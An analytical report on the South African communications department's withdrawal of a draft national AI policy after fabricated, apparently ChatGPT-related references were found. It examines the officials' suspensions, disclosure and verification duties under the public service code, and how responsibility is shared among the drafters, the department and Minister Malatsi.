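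Home Affairs also asked its lawyers to search more widely, going back to 2022, so they could find false references in documents that nobody had complained about. In the reported parts of the 26 May briefing, the DCDT's officials discussed one document and new rules for future ones, but did not announce a search of the department's other policies. People who use ChatGPT to edit one document may well have used it on others.

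Neither approach guarantees that the findings will be made public. Jordan-Dyani promised the committee updates once the processes had ended, and cited labour law and fairness to the officials as her grounds for saying little before then. Those are good reasons to withhold names and the evidence against individuals, but much weaker reasons to withhold the title of the Chilean document or the date of the version in which the false references first appeared. The department could publish both without identifying anyone, after the hearings if necessary. Malatsi had promised Parliament an explanation, which a list of penalties would not provide. Using law firms does not necessarily make a process more open, since a client can often keep legal advice confidential.

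News searches found no announcement of the outcome for the two DCDT officials. The latest article consulted, by Schutters, is dated 21 September 2026, 12 weeks after the 60 days would have ended if counted from the suspensions. The cases may have ended without publicity, and the searches did not cover written replies to questions in Parliament. South African departments usually publish figures on misconduct hearings, without names, in their annual reports, but the report covering these suspensions will not appear until after the financial year ends in March 2027. The Home Affairs announcement dates from the first day of that department's suspensions, so it gives no outcome for those officials either.

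## What the department meant by irresponsible use of AI tools

Jordan-Dyani said on 30 April, in the statement that Moyo quoted, that "the irresponsible use of AI tools compromised the integrity of the policy document." She did not say what made the use irresponsible. She could have meant that officials should not have used AI at all, should not have hidden that they used it, or should not have trusted its output, and an official facing a charge would need a different defence to each.

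The opposition uMkhonto weSizwe (MK) Party had already objected to similar wording. According to Daily News (2026), the party accused Malatsi of blaming "AI-generated citations" as though the tool, rather than its users, were at fault. "Technology does not remove responsibility; it demands more of it," the party said. The criticism was a little unfair to Malatsi, who had said in the same sentence as the phrase the party quoted that nobody had properly verified the citations.

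### How the accusation changed

Malatsi's explanation of 26 April was more precise than Jordan-Dyani's four days later, because he identified a failure to verify. He also told the radio station 702 that "there's a feeling of being misled," as Goba (2026) reported in *Malatsi says there'll be consequences for those responsible*. He suggested that the department had relied on the professional integrity of the people who worked on the draft, and that some of them had let it down. In his letter to Diko on 28 April, he stressed that officials must meet the highest ethical and professional standards.

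The minister said he felt misled, which is a strong word to use about his own department, but he did not say who had misled whom. Being misled does not have to mean that anyone lied. A minister who receives a reference list will normally assume that somebody found the works on it, and a drafter who knows otherwise can mislead him by not correcting that assumption.

In his budget speech in May, Malatsi told Parliament that generative AI "was used irresponsibly" during the drafting, according to *Communications and Digital Technologies Dept Budget Vote 2026/27*. Again he did not define the term. He and Jordan-Dyani came closest to defining it at the committee's briefing on 26 May, when they said that the department was not treating AI use itself as misconduct. Moonstone reported that they were concerned about officials using AI without saying so, "combined with the failure to verify sources".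 Malatsi still spoke of "the irresponsible use of generative AI" at the same meeting, according to The Citizen.

The narrower meaning mattered to the two suspended officials, who had by then acknowledged that ChatGPT was involved in the editing. If using AI were itself misconduct, that acknowledgement would have largely proved the case against them, and anyone else in the department who had used a chatbot to edit text could have faced the same charge. Under the definition of 26 May, the department still had to show what each official had failed to disclose or check.

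It remained unclear how much of the draft the accusation covered. Parliament's notice of the briefing referred to allegations that "portions of the document contained AI-generated content", which could include the policy's own text. The African Mirror asked in a commentary whether AI had produced the literature review, the founding values or the summary of public comments. Jordan-Dyani's remark about ChatGPT editing did not settle this, and Malatsi told MPs only that nothing in the document's substance had raised suspicions of undeclared AI use during drafting.

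### Use, disclosure, verification and deceit

"Irresponsible use" can cover at least four kinds of conduct: using an AI tool, not telling colleagues about it, not verifying its output, and knowingly inserting a false source. By 26 May the department had alleged that officials did not disclose their use of AI or verify its output. It had said that using AI was not in itself misconduct, and it had not publicly accused anyone of knowingly inserting a false source. The department gave these descriptions to the press and MPs, and any formal charges may have been wider or narrower.

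Stellenbosch University (2026), in guidance that mentions the withdrawn policy, defines a fabricated reference as a source that does not exist. Under that definition, a person can include one in a document without knowing it, although the word "fabricated", which appears often in coverage of the affair, can suggest deceit.

Malatsi complained to MPs that nobody had told his office about any reliance on AI, and separately that nobody had warned it about unverified references. Drafts sometimes carry a disclaimer of the second kind, he said, according to ITWeb. A manager who read that nobody had checked the references would have known to check them, but a note that ChatGPT had edited the text would have given no particular reason to do so.

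For that reason, Malatsi's view of the affair is only partly convincing. He suggested that the failure to disclose the use of AI, rather than the use itself, had turned a drafting mistake into a problem of credibility. Disclosure might well have kept him from feeling misled, but the references would still have been false. It could have kept them out of the draft only if someone had then checked them, and by his own account the department had no system for doing so. The failure to check is the more direct cause of the false references in the Government Gazette.

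The most serious allegation, and the hardest to prove, would be that an official knowingly inserted fake references. An official might also do something between an honest mistake and a lie, such as pasting in a chatbot's list of sources despite knowing that chatbots often invent them, and avoiding checking it closely. People drafting a national AI policy could hardly claim that they had never heard of hallucination, so a disciplinary chairperson might judge their carelessness more harshly than that of a clerk in another department. But knowing that chatbots invent sources would not prove that they knew a particular article did not exist.

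### Testing the definition

The department's definition of irresponsible use makes more sense as two separate duties, to disclose the use of AI and to verify the references, either of which an official can breach. The word "combined" implies that irresponsible use requires both concealment and a failure to verify. On that reading, an official who told her manager that she edited the draft with ChatGPT, but checked none of the references, would have done nothing wrong. The department can hardly have meant that, since a false reference could reach the public just as easily. Her honesty would still matter, because a manager who knew about the ChatGPT editing and asked no questions would share the blame.

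An official might hide his use of ChatGPT but look up every reference and remove the false ones. He would not have compromised the integrity of the document, which was the harm Jordan-Dyani described on 30 April. He would still have failed to disclose his use of AI, which was half of the complaint on 26 May. Whether he deserved discipline would depend on whether anyone had told him to declare it or had asked him about it. If he denied it when his manager asked, he was dishonest, and it makes little difference that the lie was about AI.

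The Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University has since proposed that officials be more open about their use of AI the more it contributes to a decision. Its researchers do not expect officials to disclose every exchange with a chatbot. By that standard, officials need not mention that a chatbot corrected their commas, but they should disclose that it supplied their evidence.

A third official might translate a foreign document without AI and copy a reference from it without checking that the cited work exists. If it doesn't, the reference is as false as one invented by a chatbot. He could be accused of careless work, but not of using AI tools irresponsibly. If he had used translation software, AI would have been involved, even though the translation didn't cause the error.

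This last case resembles Jordan-Dyani's explanation to the committee that the references came from a Chilean document. If the investigation confirmed that they were already in the Spanish text, the ChatGPT editing would be largely unrelated to the false references. The officials would have failed to verify a source, and any irresponsible use of AI might have been by an author in Chile. The department would have correctly reported the false references but misidentified their cause.

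### Whether officials had broken a rule on AI

At the briefing, MK Party MP Adil Nchabeleng accepted that using AI was not wrong in principle and asked what guidelines the department had. According to ITWeb, Malatsi replied that officials had a duty to disclose AI use and that the department had fallen short on verification systems. He did not name a guideline. Moonstone reported that the department would formalise its expectations "going forward", which suggests that it previously had only informal ones, if any.

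The wider public service seems to have had little more guidance to offer. The withdrawn draft included a plan to develop and publish National AI Policy Guidelines in 2026/27, so its drafters were working without them. In September 2025 the justice minister, Mmamoloko Kubayi, said that South Africa did not yet "have a policy as a country" on AI, according to *Justice department taps into AI to improve its work* (2025) from SAnews, the government news agency. She was talking about national policy, though, and a department can set internal rules without one.

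Leah Molatseli, a legal technology specialist, told The Namibian, apparently in 2025, that guidance on government AI use was scattered, very general or absent. She said nobody had broken it down so that a professional could say "this is what I can do, this is what I can't do".

By 2024, the National School of Government, which trains public servants, was running masterclasses to raise awareness of AI, according to the parliamentary monitoring site People's Assembly. The public service department was meanwhile collecting international best practice on digital government, with the DCDT as one of its partners. The OECD's *4IR Training Programs to Capacitate Public Servants* (2025) lists the school's digital skills programme, which also dates from 2024, as non-binding. An official who attended a masterclass might have learned that chatbots invent sources, but would not have been given a rule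 to follow.

An unpublished circular or a clause in the DCDT's computer-use policy could still have covered AI use. But if the department had a written rule requiring officials to declare AI use, the minister had good reason to mention it when an MP asked. Most likely, no specific rule on generative AI applied to the drafters before April 2026.

This weakens the non-disclosure allegation in particular. Under South African labour law, an employer who disciplines someone for breaking a workplace rule generally has to show that the rule existed and that the employee knew, or should have known, about it. An official could say that nobody had asked for a declaration and that colleagues didn't declare their use of spelling checkers and search engines. The non-verification allegation is stronger, since checking that a cited work exists was part of competent research long before ChatGPT.

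### What the code of conduct requires

Without a specific rule, the department would have to rely on general duties. The code of conduct in Acts Online's *Public Service Regulations, 2016* (2016) requires public servants to carry out their duties "in a professional and competent manner" (regulation 14(d)). This duty is the simplest basis for a charge over unchecked references, and it would apply equally to an official who copied an unchecked reference by hand.

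Regulation 14(k) requires public servants to give "honest and impartial advice, based on all available relevant information". A draft policy submitted to a minister is arguably advice, and an invented article is not information. The provision would fit best if the department could show that an official knew the reference list was unreliable and did not say so. Regulation 14(j) also requires public servants to promote transparent and accountable administration. That gives some support to a duty to disclose AI use, but it is so general that an official could reasonably object that it does not clearly require them to declare using ChatGPT.

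Since November 2023, regulation 14(s) has also forbidden conduct that brings a department or the public service into disrepute. Malatsi called the affair "a major embarrassment", so the department could easily show the damage. But the size of a scandal depends partly on whether a journalist notices, so two officials can make the same mistake and cause very different amounts of embarrassment. The department would do better to prove the carelessness first and treat the embarrassment as a reason for a heavier penalty.

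Under Regulation 91, also reproduced by Acts Online, senior managers have further duties to display "the highest possible standards of ethical conduct" and to maintain professionalism and integrity when dealing with political office-bearers. This provision comes closest to Malatsi's complaint about being misled, and his letter to Diko used similar language. However, it covers only the Senior Management Service, and the department has not disclosed the two officials' ranks.

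A breach of the code can lead to discipline. The Western Cape Education Department's *Code of Conduct for Public Service*, a manual explaining an earlier version of the code, describes the code's main purpose as promoting exemplary conduct, but adds that an employee who breaches any provision is guilty of misconduct. The manual predates the 2016 regulations, so it shows how the state has understood the code but does not establish how a chairperson would apply it now.

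Under regulation 14(b) of the code, public servants must also be creative and "seek innovative ways to solve problems", within the law. An official could fairly cite this to defend using ChatGPT to edit a long document, but not to defend leaving the references unchecked.

Using an AI tool might by itself have broken the code in one way. Regulation 14(m) forbids employees to release official information without authority, and someone who pastes an unpublished draft into ChatGPT sends it to an outside company. Molatseli had warned that public servants might expose sensitive government data in this way. The department has not alleged such a breach, and it is debatable whether pasting a draft counts as a release. The harm would also be small for a document that the government intended to publish.

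### The internal framework

In his budget speech, Malatsi promised that the department would enforce "an internal responsible AI use policy" and review how it develops policies. Reports of the 26 May briefing disagree about how far the AI use policy had progressed. Moonstone wrote that the department had begun developing a framework. Mzekandaba reported that Jordan-Dyani said the framework had already gone through the department's governance structures and the department was enforcing it, and The Citizen wrote that the department had "imposed" it. Perhaps officials had approved a short framework and were still working out the procedures under it. None of the three reports quotes the framework.

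Jordan-Dyani wanted officials to be required to disclose their use of AI and validate the output. The department would make clear who was accountable for AI-generated material in official work. She also wanted a consistent understanding of when officials may use AI and which checks should follow. The reports do not cover details a drafter would need day to day, such as whether officials must declare a grammar correction made with AI or may put an unpublished document into a public chatbot.

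The framework would at least supply the missing rule. Regulation 11(d), as published by Acts Online, requires public servants to follow lawful instructions that apply to their duties and to try to be familiar with them. Once the DCDT has told its staff to declare AI use, an official who conceals it breaches an instruction, even if every reference is sound. The department could not fairly apply that instruction to drafting done before it was issued.

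Jordan-Dyani said the department was working with the National School of Government on training and guidance for the rest of government. The school has trained more than 600,000 people since it was founded, according to Buthelezi (2026), in *Public Service and Administration Dept Budget 2026/27*. In that speech, on 19 May, the public service minister also spoke of compulsory courses in digital transformation and cybersecurity, and said that "governance capability cannot remain voluntary". He did not announce a rule on generative AI, although the DCDT had suspended officials less than three weeks earlier.

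His deputy, Pinky Kekana, did not announce one that day either. In *Public Service and Administration Dept Budget Vote 2026/27* (Kekana, 2026), she spoke about AI mainly as something for the state to adopt, including a chatbot for public servants built on a model from Meta. The government news agency, SAnews, reported in *DPSA to launch Batho Pele AI Chatbot* (2026) that the department planned to launch the chatbot on 31 July to give staff quick answers about policies, circulars and legislation. A government that gives its staff a chatbot cannot easily treat using one as misconduct, so the DCDT's distinction between use and careless use fits the general direction of policy.

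The Policy Innovation Lab's disclosure standard comes from principles it published in July, after a webinar held with a branch of the Presidency. The researchers also advise officials to verify every AI-generated claim, keep the ability to do essential work without AI, and name a person who remains responsible for the final advice. The principles are not binding, and the researchers deliberately left the choice of safeguards to governments.

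### Checks that do not depend on disclosure

Malatsi told the committee that some people would fail to disclose their use of AI, "whether intentionally or unintentionally", and that the department therefore needed internal guardrails that worked even without disclosure. Jordan-Dyani also wanted to move beyond self-disclosure to stronger verification.

They had good reasons. Officials who have used AI carelessly are the least likely to declare it, particularly after seeing two colleagues suspended. Others may not realise they have anything to declare, because software companies now build generative AI into ordinary word processors and search engines. Consultants, other departments or foreign governments may send material without a declaration, and the official who forwards it may not know whether its author used AI.

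Malatsi spoke of "AI authentication and verification systems", which could mean software that estimates whether a machine wrote a passage. Such software doesn't test accuracy, so it might flag a sound paragraph that ChatGPT had polished and pass a false reference that someone had typed in by hand. Looking up each reference would catch a false one wherever it came from, even if the source was a Chilean document. At five minutes each, one person could look up the 39 published works in the withdrawn draft's list in a little over three hours.

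The Department of Home Affairs announced on 30 April that it would add "AI checks and declarations" to its internal approval process. According to BusinessTech, its minister, Leon Schreiber, said that all departments under DA ministers would have to build AI verification into policy approval, and that he would ask Cabinet to extend the requirement across government.

The Home Affairs case also suggests that looking up titles is not enough. The initial review by Home Affairs indicated that someone had generated the references and attached them after the white paper was written, since the text did not cite them. Even if every work on the list had been real and a title search had found nothing wrong, the list would still have misrepresented the research behind the policy. A reviewer has to open the source and compare it with the sentence it is supposed to support to catch that, which takes much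 longer than five minutes.

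## Whether responsibility ends with two officials

When Malatsi withdrew the draft policy on 26 April 2026, he promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance. Four days later the DCDT suspended two officials. In her statement, Jordan-Dyani called this an "initial step", which allowed for action against others, but news reports up to late November mention no further suspensions.

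Whether the department should have stopped at two officials depends on the kind of responsibility. An official who puts a false reference into a document is to blame for that act. A manager who should have had the document checked is responsible for poor oversight, even if she never saw the reference list. A minister has to explain to Parliament what went wrong in his department, whether or not he made a mistake. In the argument after the withdrawal, people used "accountability" to mean all three.

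### The case against the drafters

Malatsi made this case himself soon after the withdrawal. He spoke of "a trust we bestow on our teams and officials", according to eNCA's *Malatsi calls AI policy blunder 'quite embarrassing'*, and he told the radio station 702 that he felt misled.

A minister cannot look up every reference in every document that reaches him. Mzekandaba (2026) noted in *ANC wants Malatsi dragged to Parly over botched draft AI policy* that Malatsi's department writes policy and oversees 11 state-owned entities. Malatsi has to assume that officials who submit research have done it properly. By his account, nobody had told his office that the drafters had used AI or left references unchecked, so he had no particular reason to doubt the list. The drafters could have found the problem by searching for a few titles.

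This is a fair description of how ministers work, but it explains only why Malatsi did not check the references, not why nobody did. People normally trust a reference list because someone other than its author has looked at it. According to Goba, Malatsi conceded to 702 that vigilance had been "insufficient".

Article One found its six suspect entries by going through the reference list. Malatsi's office could have done the same without the drafters declaring that they had used ChatGPT.

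Anyone who received text from somebody else can also make the argument from trust, and that may include the suspended officials. They acknowledged the use of ChatGPT in editing, but the DCDT has not said whether they compiled the reference list or supervised the people who did. A senior official who got the list from a junior colleague or a consultant could say, as Malatsi did, that he had relied on other people's professional integrity. The department could answer that the official was closer to the work and had more time to check it. That is a good reason to expect more of him than of the minister, but he would then be accused of weak supervision, which is also what the minister's critics allege against the minister.

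### The department's checks

At the portfolio committee's briefing on 26 May, MPs worried that the two officials might become scapegoats for the department's lack of oversight, according to ITWeb. They asked how two people could be the whole explanation when the draft had passed through several stages of review and approval.

The MK Party had made the same argument a month earlier. *Minister Solly Malatsi's withdrawal of draft national AI policy* (Tembo, 2026) quoted the party's description of a chain that ran from officials, advisers and legal teams through senior management to the minister's desk. The party called it "damning" that nobody in that chain had noticed.

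What is known about this draft fits that general picture of how policies move through government. ITWeb reported that, before the draft was published, a deputy director-general told MPs that all five government clusters (groups of departments with related work) had agreed that it should go to Cabinet. He expected it to pass through cluster committees in early March and reach Cabinet later that month. Malatsi conceded in a television interview that the draft had gone through multiple institutional processes and that the problem had gone unnoticed in all of them.

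A draft can pass several reviews without anyone checking its references. An official in another department reads a draft AI policy to see how it would affect that department, and a lawyer reads it for conflicts with existing law. Neither would normally look up a journal article. If every reader assumes that an earlier one has checked the sources, adding readers does not make a check more likely. It may make one less likely, because each approval makes the document look safer to the next reader.

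Malatsi accepted much of this. He told the committee that without systems for catching undisclosed AI use, "we found ourselves vulnerable". Moonstone reported him as saying that an honest account would show "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". If he is right, disciplinary hearings can address only part of the problem.

Jordan-Dyani denied that the department was looking for scapegoats and said that the most important thing was "really instilling the issues of accountability". Her denial is weak evidence, since a department that wanted scapegoats would say the same. Even if the two officials made serious mistakes, they would still be scapegoats if they were also taking the blame for other people's.

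It would be more useful to know whether investigators also questioned the people who approved the draft. Malatsi had promised consequences for those responsible for quality assurance, but the department has not said what role either suspended official had. If one was supposed to check the other's work, the suspensions address more of the failure than the MPs feared. If both were drafters, nobody responsible for quality assurance is publicly known to have faced consequences.

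Blaming the system can excuse everyone. Somebody added an article by "Babatunde and Mnguni" to the reference list, and the lack of a procedure does not explain how it got there. Jordan-Dyani runs the department, so its lack of checks is partly her responsibility.

The department's remedies suggest it took the systems explanation seriously. MyBroadband's *Deadline to fix South Africa's botched AI policy announced* (2026) reports that a seven-member expert panel will review the evidence as well as the text, and will say at the end whether the redraft reflects its advice. The members are unpaid, and the department covers only logistics and support. When asked whether government had the capability to lead policy in such a fast-moving field, Malatsi replied, "The truth of the matter is we don't," and a shortage of expertise across government is hard to blame on two officials.

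However, the panel does not fix the department's own checks, because it advises officials on a single policy while they draft it. MPs asked Malatsi how he had chosen the members and why he had preferred a small panel to a colloquium with many stakeholders. He said that the panel balanced different skills and that the department would still consult others.

The new timetable has already slipped. In May, Malatsi wanted the policy finished by the end of the financial year (31 March 2027), according to The Citizen. By late October, the drafting team was working towards a deadline of 30 November, van Rooyen reported, and the redraft was not due to reach Cabinet until March, about when the department had hoped to finish the policy.

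The delay could mean that officials are working more carefully, or that they still lack the capacity Malatsi said was missing. If the timetable holds, the public will get a new draft about a year after the first one.

### The minister and the Cabinet

Two days before the suspensions, the *Statement on Minister Malatsi's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from the ANC's study group on communications called the affair one of the most alarming "failures of ministerial oversight" in the recent history of South Africa's digital governance. The group accepted that a minister can delegate drafting, even to a machine, but said "one may never abdicate the responsibility for intellectual leadership and human judgment".

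The group demanded an early appearance by Malatsi and a full account of the internal review, including which officials were responsible. It also demanded that the department redraft the policy through genuine consultation and human expertise instead of "AI-generated shortcuts".

Parts of the statement are overstated. Its title refers to the minister's own use of AI in drafting the policy, but nothing published suggests that Malatsi used an AI tool on it. The ANC also did not hold the minister solely responsible, since it wanted to know which officials had done the work.

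The ANC did not call for Malatsi's resignation. Malebo Kobe, an opposition MP, came closer to doing so in the 12 May debate on the department's budget, saying that any minister whose signature was on such a document "would have long resigned" (Molefe, 2026, *Malatsi admits irresponsible AI use in policy drafting, vows tighter oversight*).

Malatsi told eNCA that he took full responsibility. "My signature is on the document as the executive authority," he said. In an interview with the public broadcaster SABC, he apologised to the country and said that the executive had to answer for "the lack of robust oversight". He said he had reviewed the policy "a lot of times" and added, "We missed this." MyBroadband's *I am sorry. It should not have happened. I am embarrassed* (2026) quotes the interview at length.

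He became more specific over time. On 26 May he told MPs that the "oversight from my end" was that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference". In September he said "we didn't interrogate the bibliography", which became the headline of Whitehead (2026). But Schutters reported that he also called his side's feedback robust from the first draft onwards.

These statements are consistent if Malatsi and his advisers read the text closely and skipped the references, as many readers do. But they weaken the argument from trust. Malatsi says he reviewed the draft repeatedly and commented on it from the start, which makes it harder for him to claim that he depended entirely on his officials than it would be for a minister who had barely seen it.

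It would still be unreasonable to expect a minister to look up 67 references. It would be more reasonable to expect him to ask who had done so, since that takes no technical knowledge. He does not say in his reported remarks that he asked. If he did, and someone assured him that the references were sound, his complaint of being misled would be much stronger.

MyBroadband noted that the two men *Rapport* named had joined the department before Malatsi became minister in July 2024. If they are the suspended officials, which the department has not confirmed, Malatsi inherited them. By April 2026, however, he had been in office for 21 months, long enough to ask how the department checked its documents.

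MyBroadband also made the main reply to the ANC, pointing out that President Cyril Ramaphosa and the ANC's own Cabinet members had approved the draft before publication, which the party's statement did not acknowledge. If approving a document with false references is a failure of oversight, then Ramaphosa and those Cabinet members also failed.

The reply exposes an inconsistency in the ANC's position, but it does little to defend Malatsi. Other people's failure to notice the references does not excuse his. Cabinet also had a better excuse than he did, since it was further from the drafting and relied on him, as the responsible minister, to bring it a sound document, much as he relied on his officials.

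### Blame, oversight and the duty to account

The drafters, the department and the minister can all be responsible, because one party's responsibility does not reduce another's. A surgeon who leaves a swab inside a patient has been careless even if the hospital never counts its swabs. The hospital should still count them, and its director may have to explain the incident to a public inquiry despite having had no part in the operation.

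By this reasoning, whoever added the false references to the draft policy is to blame for adding them, even though no one checked. The department's managers are responsible for the lack of a check, even if they did not know about the references. Malatsi shares that responsibility to the extent that he could have asked for a check and did not.

Malatsi also has a separate duty to account to Parliament. Section 92 of the South African Constitution makes Cabinet members accountable to Parliament "collectively and individually" and requires them to give it full and regular reports on matters under their control. This duty does not depend on fault, so Malatsi would not meet it by proving that an official had misled him, and explaining what happened would not be an admission of misconduct. The word "collectively" also gives some constitutional support to MyBroadband's point about the ANC ministers.

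Taking responsibility is also different from bearing consequences. Malatsi apologised, withdrew the draft and said he took full responsibility, but he kept his post. The suspended officials kept their pay but had to stop working and faced disciplinary hearings that could end in dismissal. Kobe evidently thought a minister's responsibility should have consequences for him beyond an apology. But resignation is a political matter, and the decision to dismiss a minister belongs to the president, who had approved the same draft.

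The explanations do conflict in the disciplinary hearings. An official can argue that the lack of a procedure makes the mistake less serious, and can quote the minister in support. Under South African labour law, employers are also expected to treat similar cases alike. If several managers passed the draft on without checking its references, either official could ask why the department had not charged the others. The department would then have to show that the two had done something worse, such as adding the references themselves or knowing they were unreliable. Malatsi was probably right about the systems, but his admission may have made the department's case harder to win.

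### What Parliament found out

The meeting took place on 26 May, later than the ANC had wanted but earlier than Malatsi had proposed. Parliament had announced a briefing on "the circumstances surrounding the withdrawal" of the policy, but MPs complained that the department's presentation was "brief" and concentrated on remedies without explaining what had happened.

MPs learned more by asking questions. Shaik Subrathie, who had issued the ANC's statement, asked whether anyone had used AI at any stage of the policy's development and, if so, whether a person had overseen it. In response, Malatsi admitted that he had not verified each reference, and Jordan-Dyani then told the committee about ChatGPT. The ANC therefore got the appearance it had demanded, but only part of the account. Press reports of the meeting do not show that MPs learned who was responsible for quality assurance, who approved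 the reference list, or when the false entries first appeared.

Malatsi told MPs that the draft contained at most six hallucinated references, but he may have been wrong, because two published lists together contain seven suspect references. One list comes from Article One's letter to the minister, part of which the activist Zackie Achmat had published. MyBroadband reproduced that list of six in April. Four of the six are among the five that News24 printed, and the other two are entries 19 and 22. News24's fifth example, attributed to the *Journal of African Law*, is not on Article One's list.

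No published report says that anyone has asked the journals about entries 19 and 22, so the total of seven is unconfirmed. But Article One had sent its list to Malatsi a month before the briefing. If his office had compared that list with News24's article, it would have seen that six might be too low.

The next reported friction between the committee and the department was over the redraft. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reports that in November, officials working on the redraft told the committee they had no mandate to brief MPs about it. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) also reports that the committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act at the time.

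This was not a refusal to discuss the suspensions, and it does not show that the department was hiding the results of its investigation. Civil servants speak to Parliament for their department and may have good reason not to present an unfinished policy that their minister has not cleared. But the same committee had complained six months earlier about how little the department told it, and a policy that failed partly because nobody looked at it closely would benefit from more outside readers.

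Malatsi is also responsible for the officials' lack of a mandate. He has the constitutional duty to report, and he could have authorised them to speak or attended himself. The committee can summon him if he does not attend. As of late November, there were no news reports that he had given the committee the full explanation he promised in April.
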